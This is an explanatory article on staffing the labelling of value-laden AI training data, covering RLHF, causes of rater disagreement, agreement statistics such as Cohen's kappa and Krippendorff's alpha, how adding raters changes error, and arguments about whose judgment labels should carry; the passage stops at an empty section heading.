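# Who should label value-laden training data: one expert, a small trained team or a large diverse pool

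## What value-laden labels are and how agreement between raters is measured

Value-laden labels are people's answers to questions about examples of an AI system's behaviour that cannot be settled by facts alone, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or which of two replies is more appropriate. Companies train their models partly on such labels. The person who gives a label is a rater (papers also use annotator or labeler), and each thing to be labelled is an item. An AI model sometimes stands in for the person. Raters often disagree about value-laden items, so a developer has to choose whether to train on labels from one expert, a small team that shares guidelines, or a large and varied pool of people.

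Suppose a user tells a chatbot that work has been going badly, that they have stopped sleeping, and that everyone would probably be better off without them. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, that the user matters, and that talking to family or a doctor could help. Three raters have to label the reply "good practice", "weak but low risk" or "potentially harmful". Anna labels it good practice because she finds nothing in it that could hurt anyone. Ben labels it weak but low risk because he thinks it is so generic that the user might just close the chat instead of getting help. Carla labels it potentially harmful because the chatbot never told the user it was an AI and assumed they had family they could talk to.

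None of the raters in this example has misread anything. The example is invented, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found three outlooks much like these among psychiatrists rating chatbot replies. The three options simplify the scale that a team of clinicians used in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

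### How a label reaches the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using labels to shape a model's behaviour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps.

The first step is collection, in which raters read a prompt with its candidate replies and record a judgment, often by marking which of two replies is better. Such a record is called a preference label.

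Next, if several raters labelled the same item, the developer merges their answers, which is called aggregation. For the reply above a majority vote gives no winner. Averaging does give one: if good practice counts as 3, weak as 2 and harmful as 1, the mean is 2, and the dataset now holds Ben's label as though Anna and Carla had agreed with him. (A soft label would instead record that a third of the raters stood behind each answer.)

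The developer then trains a separate model, called a reward model, on the merged labels to score any reply, including the vast majority that no rater will see. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Developers use a reward model because it is very hard to write a formula for good behaviour, and formulas that look sensible tend to have loopholes. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a separate reward model lets developers test the learned standard by itself and use unlabelled examples. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning and adjusts the main model directly on the raters' comparisons.

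On either route, a fairly small number of judgments affects how the chatbot responds in many conversations. If most raters share Carla's view about disclosure, the finished chatbot may start reminding users that it is an AI in conversations that have nothing to do with self-harm. If aggregation has already turned her label into a 2, no later step can recover what she objected to.

### Three ways to staff the work

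When a single expert labels the data, every label is held to one standard by someone who knows the field. The developer knows whose judgment the model is learning and can ask the expert about hard cases. But no second rater can catch the expert's mistakes, and any peculiarity in the expert's outlook becomes the standard. With only one rater, the developer also can't measure agreement between people.

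A trained team is meant to apply a shared standard rather than one person's. Its members follow written guidelines and discuss practice cases until their labels come closer together, a process called rater calibration. In Bentley and colleagues' study, six licensed clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, went through training and calibration. Three of them then independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations to catch drift. According to James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, untrained raters vary more, and structured feedback and worked examples make them more consistent. James also warns that a group of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they all share.

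A large diverse pool is meant to produce labels that reflect more than one profession's or one office's idea of harm. A diverse pool covers many kinds of people, while a representative pool also matches their shares in some population, which somebody first has to choose. Representativeness takes many raters per item. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that capturing the spread of opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, perhaps hundreds. One project they cite gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Most datasets have far fewer raters per item, so a developer can learn very little even from a large pool about how opinion divides on any single reply.

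### Why raters disagree

When Anna marks a reply good and Carla marks it harmful, their disagreement can have quite different causes.

One is careless error. Anna skimmed the conversation, or clicked the wrong button late in a shift. Errors like this don't repeat reliably, and if Anna sees the same reply again next week she may well label it differently. Developers can therefore estimate carelessness by slipping some items in twice and measuring self-consistency, the degree to which a rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, use the medical term for this, intrarater reliability. (A changed label can also mean that the rater was torn to begin with, so the estimate is a rough one.)

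Systematic rater bias repeats from item to item. Some raters, for example, never use the top of a scale, and others take "potentially harmful" to mean "could have been better". The bias shows up as a gap between the average ratings of people who labelled the same replies.

An honest difference in values also repeats, and it shifts the averages in the same way. If Carla objects to chatbot replies that don't disclose that an AI wrote them, and hardly any replies do disclose it, she will mark down nearly all of them and look like a harsh rater. To distinguish harshness from a difference in values, a developer needs information that the labels don't contain. It can ask Carla for her reasons, check whether her low marks cluster on replies that lack the disclosure, or go over the definitions with her and see whether she changes her labels. If she changes them after learning that the harmful category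 covers only direct harm, she had misread the scale. If she understands the definition and still thinks the reply belongs in that category, she has a different view of what harm is.

Whether that view counts as a mistake depends on what the developer asked her to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own view and developers treat the results like a detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters set their own view aside and apply a written standard. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Carla's label, however principled, is an error under a prescriptive guideline that does not require disclosure, but it is the information a descriptive project is meant to collect.

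The choice also changes what a developer can do about disagreement. Röttger and colleagues write that disagreement in prescriptive work calls for action, because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need repair. Descriptive work has no specified right answer, so it is hard to tell a rater's mistake from a sincere opinion. They mainly criticize datasets whose makers never chose between the two approaches, because such data neither capture opinion properly nor encode one standard consistently.

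In prescriptive labelling, whoever writes the guidelines makes most of the value judgments. No guideline covers every case, so raters still use their personal judgment for the rest.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same items the same labels. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the raters' labels match. It includes matches that occur by chance, which happen very often when one label is much more common than the others.

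Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the share of items on which the raters would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot replies as follows.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
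| Rater A: safe | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 replies, so observed agreement is 0.85. Rater A calls 88 percent of replies safe and rater B 87 percent, so by chance they would both choose "safe" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the replies and both choose "unsafe" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. Adding these gives a chance agreement of about 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 when calculated from the unrounded figures, which means the raters achieved less than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

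The table shows why the score is so low. Of the 20 replies that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both flagged only 5. Almost all of their 85 percent agreement comes from replies that neither rater flagged.

Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of items. If the raters still disagreed on 15 replies but agreed that 45 were safe and 40 unsafe, chance agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.70. Statisticians call this sensitivity the kappa paradox. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is steadier when one label dominates. The original hundred replies therefore give 85 percent raw agreement, a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of about 0.81, all correctly calculated. For safety work, the low figure is probably the more useful warning, because the labels are meant to catch the rare unsafe replies. It would be better still if developers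 published the whole table.

For more than two raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It finds the share of rater pairs that agreed on each item, averages this share across items, and then corrects for chance in a similar way.

### Krippendorff's alpha and what a negative value means

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

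In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) defines alpha so that 1 means perfect reliability and 0 means none, as if raters could not tell the items apart. In one of his worked examples, two people sort ten items into two categories and match on six, but alpha is only 0.095. For the hundred replies above, observed disagreement is 0.15, expected disagreement is about 0.22 and alpha is about 0.32, very close to kappa.

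Alpha suits large pools because it accepts any number of raters and still works when each person has labelled only a small part of the data. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. The nominal version treats every mismatch alike, while the ordinal version treats "good practice" against "potentially harmful" as a wider split than "good practice" against "weak". This matters for value-laden labels because raters may differ by more than one step. The most common kind of disagreement between the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study was between the best rating and the worst, which accounted for 27.5 percent of the 229 pairwise disagreements. Bentley and colleagues used nominal alpha for their main result and ran the ordinal version as a check.

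Alpha can fall below zero, which means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Krippendorff gives two possible causes, sampling error and systematic disagreement. The second is easy to construct. A lenient rater gives each of ten replies a 4 out of 5, and a strict rater gives each of them a 2. Half of all the ratings are then 4s and half are 2s, so random draws from that mixture would match almost half the time. The two raters never match, and alpha is −0.9. (The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study produced a milder case of this on one of their scales.)

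Random mistakes pull alpha toward zero rather than below it, so careless errors can't easily explain a clearly negative value. An alpha well below zero, measured over a decent number of items, suggests that raters are consistently applying different standards. It doesn't show whether those standards differ because of how the raters habitually use the scale or because of their convictions.

Cohen's kappa would not show the pattern. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. A rater who only gives 4s and a rater who only gives 2s can't match by chance, so kappa for the same ten replies is exactly zero. James describes alpha and Cohen's kappa as mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete, unordered labels. In practice, their values are close when the raters use the categories at similar rates and differ when one rater is much stricter.

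### The intraclass correlation

When raters give scores, say from 1 to 5, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. In an example from Koo and Li, the true variance is 9.6 and the error variance is 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43.

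The ICC has ten forms, which can give quite different values for the same data. Some measure the reliability of a single rater and others that of the average of several raters, which is generally higher. The forms also differ in whether they measure consistency or absolute agreement. Suppose Ben scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Carla scores each one point lower. The consistency form gives a perfect 1.0 because the gap between them is constant, while the absolute-agreement form for a single rater gives 0.77. Carla's strictness doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which reply is better, but it does matter to one who blocks every reply that scores below 3, because Ben's scores would block one of the four and Carla's would block two.

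Even careful raters will get a low ICC if all the replies in a batch are about equally good, because there is little real variation to detect.

### The customary thresholds

Researchers usually describe these numbers in words. James traces the common bands for kappa to Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). For alpha, Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes a 2004 rule from Krippendorff. The ICC has two competing scales, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* presents both. The names of the bands vary slightly between authors.

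| Statistic | Customary reading |
|---|---|
| Kappa | up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 good; 0.81 and above excellent |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 or more for firm conclusions; 0.667 the lowest limit for tentative ones |
| ICC, Cicchetti's scale | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| ICC, Koo and Li's scale | below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent |

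These are conventions, and people apply them loosely. The kappa of 0.31 in the worked example counts as "fair", even though the two raters agreed on only a quarter of the replies that either of them flagged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats only values above 0.6 as acceptable. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" on one scale and "poor" on the other. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77, which is above the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set but below Krippendorff's 0.80.

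Koo and Li recommend using at least three raters and 30 varied items, and applying the bands to the whole confidence interval, not just the best estimate. Following these recommendations would prevent a good deal of over-interpretation.

### Agreement and correctness

Suppose a guideline told raters to mark a reply unsafe whenever it contained the word "suicide". Raters would agree almost perfectly and every statistic above would be near 1, but training on the labels would penalize a chatbot for giving a user the number of a suicide hotline. James explains that agreement is evidence of reliability (raters apply a scheme consistently) but does not establish validity (the scheme captures what it is supposed to capture). Raters can also agree because they share a blind spot, or because tight deadlines lead them to rely on the same superficial cues.

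An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much instructions alone can change agreement between raters. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered a descriptive question, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

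| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People were assigned to groups at random, so there is no reason to think that those with detailed guidelines held more uniform opinions about hate speech than the others. They agreed more because they followed the same guidelines. The control group suggests that the detail made the difference, since the prescriptive question with a bare definition left people about as divided as before. A kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that these guidelines can get different people to apply the same standard, but a worse definition of hate speech, written just as clearly, might have scored as well.

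In prescriptive work, low agreement usually means there is a problem with the raters or the guidelines. In descriptive work, Röttger and colleagues argue, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data. Coyne similarly considers agreement a fair test of raters when they are all aiming for the same target, such as the developer's policy or a matter of fact, but not when they are there to represent a population that is itself divided. A developer who dropped the dissenters from such a pool would lose the opinions it had recruited them to give.

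## What statistics says about adding raters

Adding raters quickly reduces some kinds of error in a set of labels but doesn't affect others. Statisticians split the error into parts to work out which kinds will shrink.

### The parts of a label's error

Suppose a reward model has to learn how to score one kind of reply, sympathetic messages that never mention a crisis line. Suppose also, for now, that such replies deserve a particular score on a scale from 1 to 5. A rater's label then breaks down as follows:

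label = correct score + shared bias + rater's own bias + momentary noise

The shared bias is the error the whole rater pool has in common, perhaps because all its members come from one profession. A rater's own bias is that person's usual distance from the pool's average. Momentary noise covers careless errors and anything else that changes from one label to the next. The equation has no separate term for honest differences in values. Carla consistently objects to replies that don't disclose that an AI wrote them, so the equation counts her objection as her own bias, or as shared bias if the rest of the pool agrees.

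Training on many items averages out a rater's random errors, because they are independent from one reply to the next, but the model still learns the rater's biases, which follow a pattern in the replies. If a rater marks down every reply of a certain kind, nothing in the labels distinguishes that habit from the standard the developer wanted.

If k raters label equal shares of the data and give N labels altogether, the expected squared error of the learned score is

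(shared bias)² + (spread between raters)² / k + (noise)² / N

Suppose the shared bias is 0.5 points, the spread (the standard deviation of the raters' own biases) is 0.6 points and the noise is 1 point. A single label from one rater has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.36 + 1 = 1.61. Averaging 1,000 labels reduces the noise term to 0.001, so almost all the remaining error is bias.

| Raters | From shared bias | From raters' own biases | Squared error after many items |
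|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding a second and third rater reduces the error by 0.24, while adding another 27 reduces it by only about 0.11 more. The error can't fall below 0.25 with any number of raters from this pool. Agreement statistics can't reveal this remaining error because all the raters share it.

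A broader pool, whose members lean in different directions, might reduce the shared bias. Suppose its spread is larger, at 0.9, but its shared bias is only 0.2. One rater from this pool would have a larger error than one from the old pool (0.85 against 0.61), but thirty raters would bring the error down to about 0.07. Diversity therefore helps by lowering the shared bias, but a developer needs a fairly large pool to offset the extra spread.

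Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how far a rater's own leanings limit reliability, using AI models as the raters. Nine of them scored the replies of 42 AI systems from 0 to 5, and the study collected 350,000 judgments in all. With one rater and an unlimited number of items, reliability approaches

system variance / (system variance + rater-by-system variance)

Here the rater-by-system variance measures how much individual raters favour particular systems. The formula doesn't include the number of items, so collecting more of them can't raise this ceiling. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, the ceiling for one rater was 0.600 based on all nine raters and 0.798 based on the six that Anand considered current. Even among those six, one rater could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.8 however many questions it rated, while five raters could.

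The ceiling also depends on the form of the question. When the raters chose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and a single rater was enough, although the raters favoured whichever reply came first by 8.6 percentage points. A rater's general strictness cancels out in such a comparison, but Carla's objection would not cancel out if only one of the two replies disclosed that it came from an AI.

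### What rater calibration changes

A strong statistical argument for a small trained team is that calibration reduces the spread among raters. If discussing practice cases cuts it from 0.6 to 0.2, three raters have an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.013 = 0.263, almost the same as thirty untrained raters.

But the calculation assumes that training doesn't change the shared bias. As raters learn to agree, they can easily converge on the opinion of whoever runs the training, picks the practice cases and rules on the disputed ones. If this raises the shared bias from 0.5 to 0.7, the error becomes 0.49 + 0.013 = 0.503, well above the 0.37 for three untrained raters. Even an increase to 0.6 would eliminate the benefit.

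The shared bias can also shrink, if the trainer's view is closer to the correct score than the team's was. Raters agree more either way, so the developer can't tell from a higher alpha whether the bias grew or shrank. Comparing the team's labels with labels from people who did not attend the training would at least show whether the team's scores have shifted.

The risk is greatest in descriptive labelling, because prescriptive labelling is meant to bring raters closer to the judgement of the person who wrote the standard.

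### The reliability of an average

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters will be from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists reports a single-rater reliability of 0.269. At that level, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, and the average of eight has a reliability of 0.746. Nine are needed to pass 0.75, where the "good" band begins on Koo and Li's scale.

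Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. For a target of 0.75, it is 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026), a creativity test for AI models that draw, uses this rule to plan its human ratings. In an earlier collection of drawings rated by people, the single-rater reliability for creativity was 0.39, and the eight ratings that a typical drawing received had a combined reliability of 0.84. For its own drawings, *PainterBench* uses the low end of the confidence interval for r, which gives twelve ratings per drawing instead of the about seven that the best estimate would give. This is a sensible precaution, because when r is small, a small change in r greatly changes the number of raters needed. If r for the psychiatrists were 0.20 instead of 0.269, the same target would require twelve raters instead of nine.

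The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that added raters resemble the first ones and that their errors are unrelated. It also counts everything the raters have in common as real differences between items. A reliability of 0.77 therefore means only that another nine raters from the same pool would produce fairly similar averages.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about yes-or-no judgments is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

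If three independent raters are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applies the same arithmetic to training labels.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
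|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |

The top row shows the theorem working in reverse. When raters are worse than chance, a larger group is wrong more reliably.

The table also assumes equally good raters. Sheng and colleagues work out when the best of three unequal raters should label alone. If the raters are 65, 70 and 75 percent accurate, their majority vote is right 78.5 percent of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If they are 50, 70 and 90 percent accurate, the majority vote is right only 80 percent of the time, so the developer should use the 90 percent rater alone. That favours the single expert, provided that the expert is that much better and the developer can tell who it is.

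Adding raters can lower accuracy when raters tend to make the same errors. Suppose half the replies are easy to judge and half are deceptive, meaning that they look supportive but are harmful. If each rater is right on 90 percent of the easy replies and 30 percent of the deceptive ones, each is right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven raters will get nearly every easy reply right but only about 8 percent of the deceptive ones, so its overall accuracy is 54 percent, lower than a single rater's.

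Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a large loss of this kind among AI raters. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Each model was right between 64 and 72 percent of the time. A panel of independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but the actual panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, practically the same as its best member. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Giving the more accurate models more weight hardly helped.

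Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where c is the average correlation between two raters' errors. With nine raters and a correlation of 0.391 the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, and no panel of similar models, however large, could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding estimate for human raters on these items was 5.8, so people share errors too, though apparently less than these models do.

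The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula, except that c is a correlation between errors and r is a correlation between scores. Under Spearman–Brown, correlated scores count as evidence that raters are responding to real differences between the items, but scores are just as correlated when raters all make the same mistake. Kohli could identify the mistakes because every item came with an answer from outside the panel, which value-laden items usually lack.

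### More items or more raters per item

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels might buy one each for 3,000 replies or three each for 1,000. Sheng and colleagues studied this choice on 12 ordinary classification datasets. They flipped the true labels at random to imitate raters of a given accuracy, trained simple models on these noisy labels and tested the models against the true labels.

Neither relabelling old examples nor labelling new ones was always better. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples already labelled and raters who were right 60 percent of the time, relabelling improved the model more. With 50 examples and raters who were right 80 percent of the time, labelling new examples did. Repeat labels are generally the better choice when raters are unreliable and the model already has enough examples that one more would improve it little. They are also the better choice when the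 items themselves are expensive, which would apply to conversations written by clinicians but hardly to replies that a chatbot can generate by the thousand.

Sheng and colleagues got more from repeat labels by choosing which items to relabel. Accuracy averaged 79 percent when they relabelled the items on which both the existing labels and the trained model were uncertain, against 74 percent when they spread the extra labels evenly. This method suits careless errors much better than differences in values. On value-laden replies, a developer would keep paying for more labels on the items people disagree about, and those labels would only confirm the disagreement.

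Adding raters to the pool can reduce the effect of individual bias even if each item gets only one label. Suppose thirty raters each label 100 different replies, assigned at random. A model trained on all 3,000 labels learns roughly the average of the thirty people's standards. In the worked example, its squared error would be about 0.26, compared with 0.61 if one person labelled all 3,000 replies. But without any overlap, the developer can't calculate agreement or find out which replies divide the pool, so it would be wise to give all thirty raters a small common set as well.

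### Merging labels before training

Developers who collect several labels per item often keep only the majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses what is lost by comparing a classifier trained on all m labels for each item with one trained only on the majority votes. Its mathematical model assumes that all raters share one underlying standard and are most likely to depart from it on borderline items.

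If the classifier's assumptions about the raters are right, the variance of its estimate of the standard falls as 1/m, where m is the number of raters per item, when it uses every label, but only as 1/√m when it uses majority votes. Ignoring constants, 25 raters per item cut the variance to a twenty-fifth in the first case and a fifth in the second. Majority voting loses information because it turns a 13–12 vote and a 25–0 vote into the same label. The only items that still carry much information are those so close to the borderline that the majority could have gone either way, and these become rarer as m grows.

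Merging labels by majority vote also makes the classifier overconfident, by a factor that grows with √m, where m is the number of raters per item. If 60 percent of raters would call a reply harmful, a majority vote among 25 of them will label it harmful about 85 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on such votes learns a probability close to 85 percent. A reward model trained this way would treat a mildly controversial reply as nearly settled.

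If some raters are more reliable than others but the classifier is trained as if they were all alike, the variance with separate labels stops shrinking as m grows, while majority voting continues to improve at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see some practical value in merging labels when a developer can't model the raters properly.

In their experiments on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, classifiers trained on all the labels were more accurate and better calibrated (their predicted probabilities were closer to the raters' split). On a set of 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the raters were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images, and the choice of method made little difference. The benefit reappeared on the 441 images where at most 90 percent of raters agreed. Value-laden replies probably resemble these contested images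 more than the easy ones. However, the theory describes raters who apply one standard imperfectly, and Anna and Carla apply different standards.

### How many raters recent studies call for

Items commonly get three to five labels each. Several recent studies suggest that this is too few for some purposes, and the number needed depends heavily on what the developer wants to learn.

One purpose of collecting more labels is to train a model to predict how people divide. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used items with 100 labels each and varied how many of those labels the models were trained on. About ten labels per item gave most of the improvement in predicting the share of people who chose each answer. Learning which items provoke disagreement took between 20 and 50 labels per item.

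Labels are also used to test which of two models is closer to human judgment. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated large groups of raters from real datasets and compared a model that matched them with a slightly distorted copy. Five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures of performance, and with a fixed budget it was sometimes better to collect as many as 100. They contrast this with a 2014 paper by Lin and colleagues, which recommends single labels on more items for training data. The two recommendations are compatible because a model can average over items during training, while a test based on the spread of opinion on each item needs enough labels per item to measure it.

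In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that a total of 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to distinguish two models on at least one measure in every dataset they tested, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the full spread of labels benefited most from extra raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows why with two posts that have the same majority label, "toxic", even though raters agree much more about one than the other.

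These simulations treated every label as coming from a new person. Real raters label many items and bring the same biases to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) tracked who gave each label. One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. On a measure that compares the spread of labels, tracking individual raters increased the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, within a total of 1,000 labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, the number of labels needed to compare models by their accuracy against the majority label rose from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per item remained best. Even these figures are for detecting a large difference, since the simulation randomly altered about 30 percent of the worse model's responses.

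For ranking several systems, the total number of raters may be more useful to consider. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech generators for Indian languages, rankings became stable at 100 to 200 raters.

A trained team of three can't supply the ten or more opinions per item that most of these studies call for, but it doesn't need to if the developer only wants it to apply one written standard.

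### The assumption of a correct answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a right verdict. Sheng and colleagues assume that every item has a true label, and Cheng and colleagues assume that a single standard underlies all the raters' answers. The worked example also assumes a correct score, and its shared bias of 0.5 is the distance from that score.

Value questions may have no such score, and whether they do is a question for philosophy, not statistics. If they don't, the spread of 0.6 between raters isn't necessarily error, and a developer who reduces it by calibration or averaging may be removing people's convictions along with their mistakes. Jafari and colleagues argue that neither merging labels nor recruiting more raters can resolve the stable differences between their psychiatrists. This is consistent with the Spearman–Brown calculation, because nine psychiatrists would give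 a steadier average than three, but that average could still combine incompatible approaches into a result none of them would endorse.

Homan and colleagues treat the distribution of responses as the truth instead of assuming a single right answer. There is then a definite quantity to estimate, such as the share of some population that would call a reply harmful. If the true share is 40 percent, an estimate from ten randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and one from a hundred people has a standard error of about 5. The shared bias is then the error from recruiting the wrong mix of people. More raters can establish that 40 percent of a population objects to a reply, but they can't settle whether a chatbot should withhold it for that reason.

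## Arguments about whose judgment the labels should carry

Whether public objections should change a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne writes that raters may extend the developer's own judgment, give evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different people and instructions, but developers seldom say which one they intend.

### Extension, evidence and authority

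In the extension role, raters stand in for the model's designers, who don't have time to label everything themselves. The raters try to predict what the designers would say, so a designer who disagrees with a label can change it. OpenAI's researchers described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

A label that serves as evidence gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or about a community's views, such as whether people in some country find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore a pharmacist's label about the dose, because it is good evidence. The labels in Anthropic's early preference data came close to serving as evidence, since the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

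When raters have the authority role, designers must follow their labels because of who gave them, even if the designers think the labels are wrong. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to follow their decisions. One objection is that the company hires the raters and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments also create the independent agencies that supervise them. The comparison holds only if the company does not interfere once labelling has begun.

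| Role | Who should label | Example question | Is agreement a fair test? | How to merge the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, and so is agreement with the designers' own labels | Usually one winning label |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Yes | Usually one winning label |
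| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | No | The share of raters behind each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | No | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Most of the table follows from whose judgment the raters are trying to capture. Raters who apply the designers' judgment are all trying to reach the same answer, so disagreement among them is noise, and a soft label, which records how the raters split, would only preserve it. When the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, that split is the information being collected.

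Asking raters whether most people in a community would be offended can hide a minority's views. If 40 percent of people find a joke offensive and everybody knows they are a minority, every rater will correctly answer no, and the labels won't show that anyone was offended. Raters in a representative sample should therefore say whether they themselves are offended. The question about most people suits a few raters who know the community well.

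Merging is hardest in the authority role. People can accept losing a vote more easily if they expect to win others, but Carla may lose the vote on disclosure thousands of times. Coyne suggests that giving extra weight to some groups may be justified here, but leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument.

### Combinations that contradict themselves

A company can't use the same raters both to extend its staff's judgment and to speak for the public. If it recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops the people who disagree with its staff, the group loses the independence that gave it authority. Calibrating the raters on worked examples has the same effect. A small trained team therefore can't claim to speak for the public, however varied its members are.

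Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. They don't conflict when a designer wants only to get the facts right or to follow the community's standards. In that case, the company should choose raters who know the facts or the community rather than raters who resemble the designer.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random from the public.

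Coyne names three failures that result from confusing the roles. One is self-defeat, where one part of the process undermines another, as when a company recruits people who have experienced different kinds of harm and then averages their answers. Another is fragmentation, which comes from vague instructions. If a company only tells its raters to check that replies are "harmless", Anna may apply what she takes to be company policy, Ben may guess what most users think, and Carla may vote for the rule she wants. They are then answering three different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why agreement is so often low. A stable gap between two raters can therefore come from different ideas of the job rather than from bias or different values.

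Misattribution occurs when a company describes its labels as the judgment of experts or the public, although its own staff largely determined them. Coyne considers this especially serious because the raters then appear to share the blame for harmful replies, while the company keeps control.

### Splitting one reply into several questions

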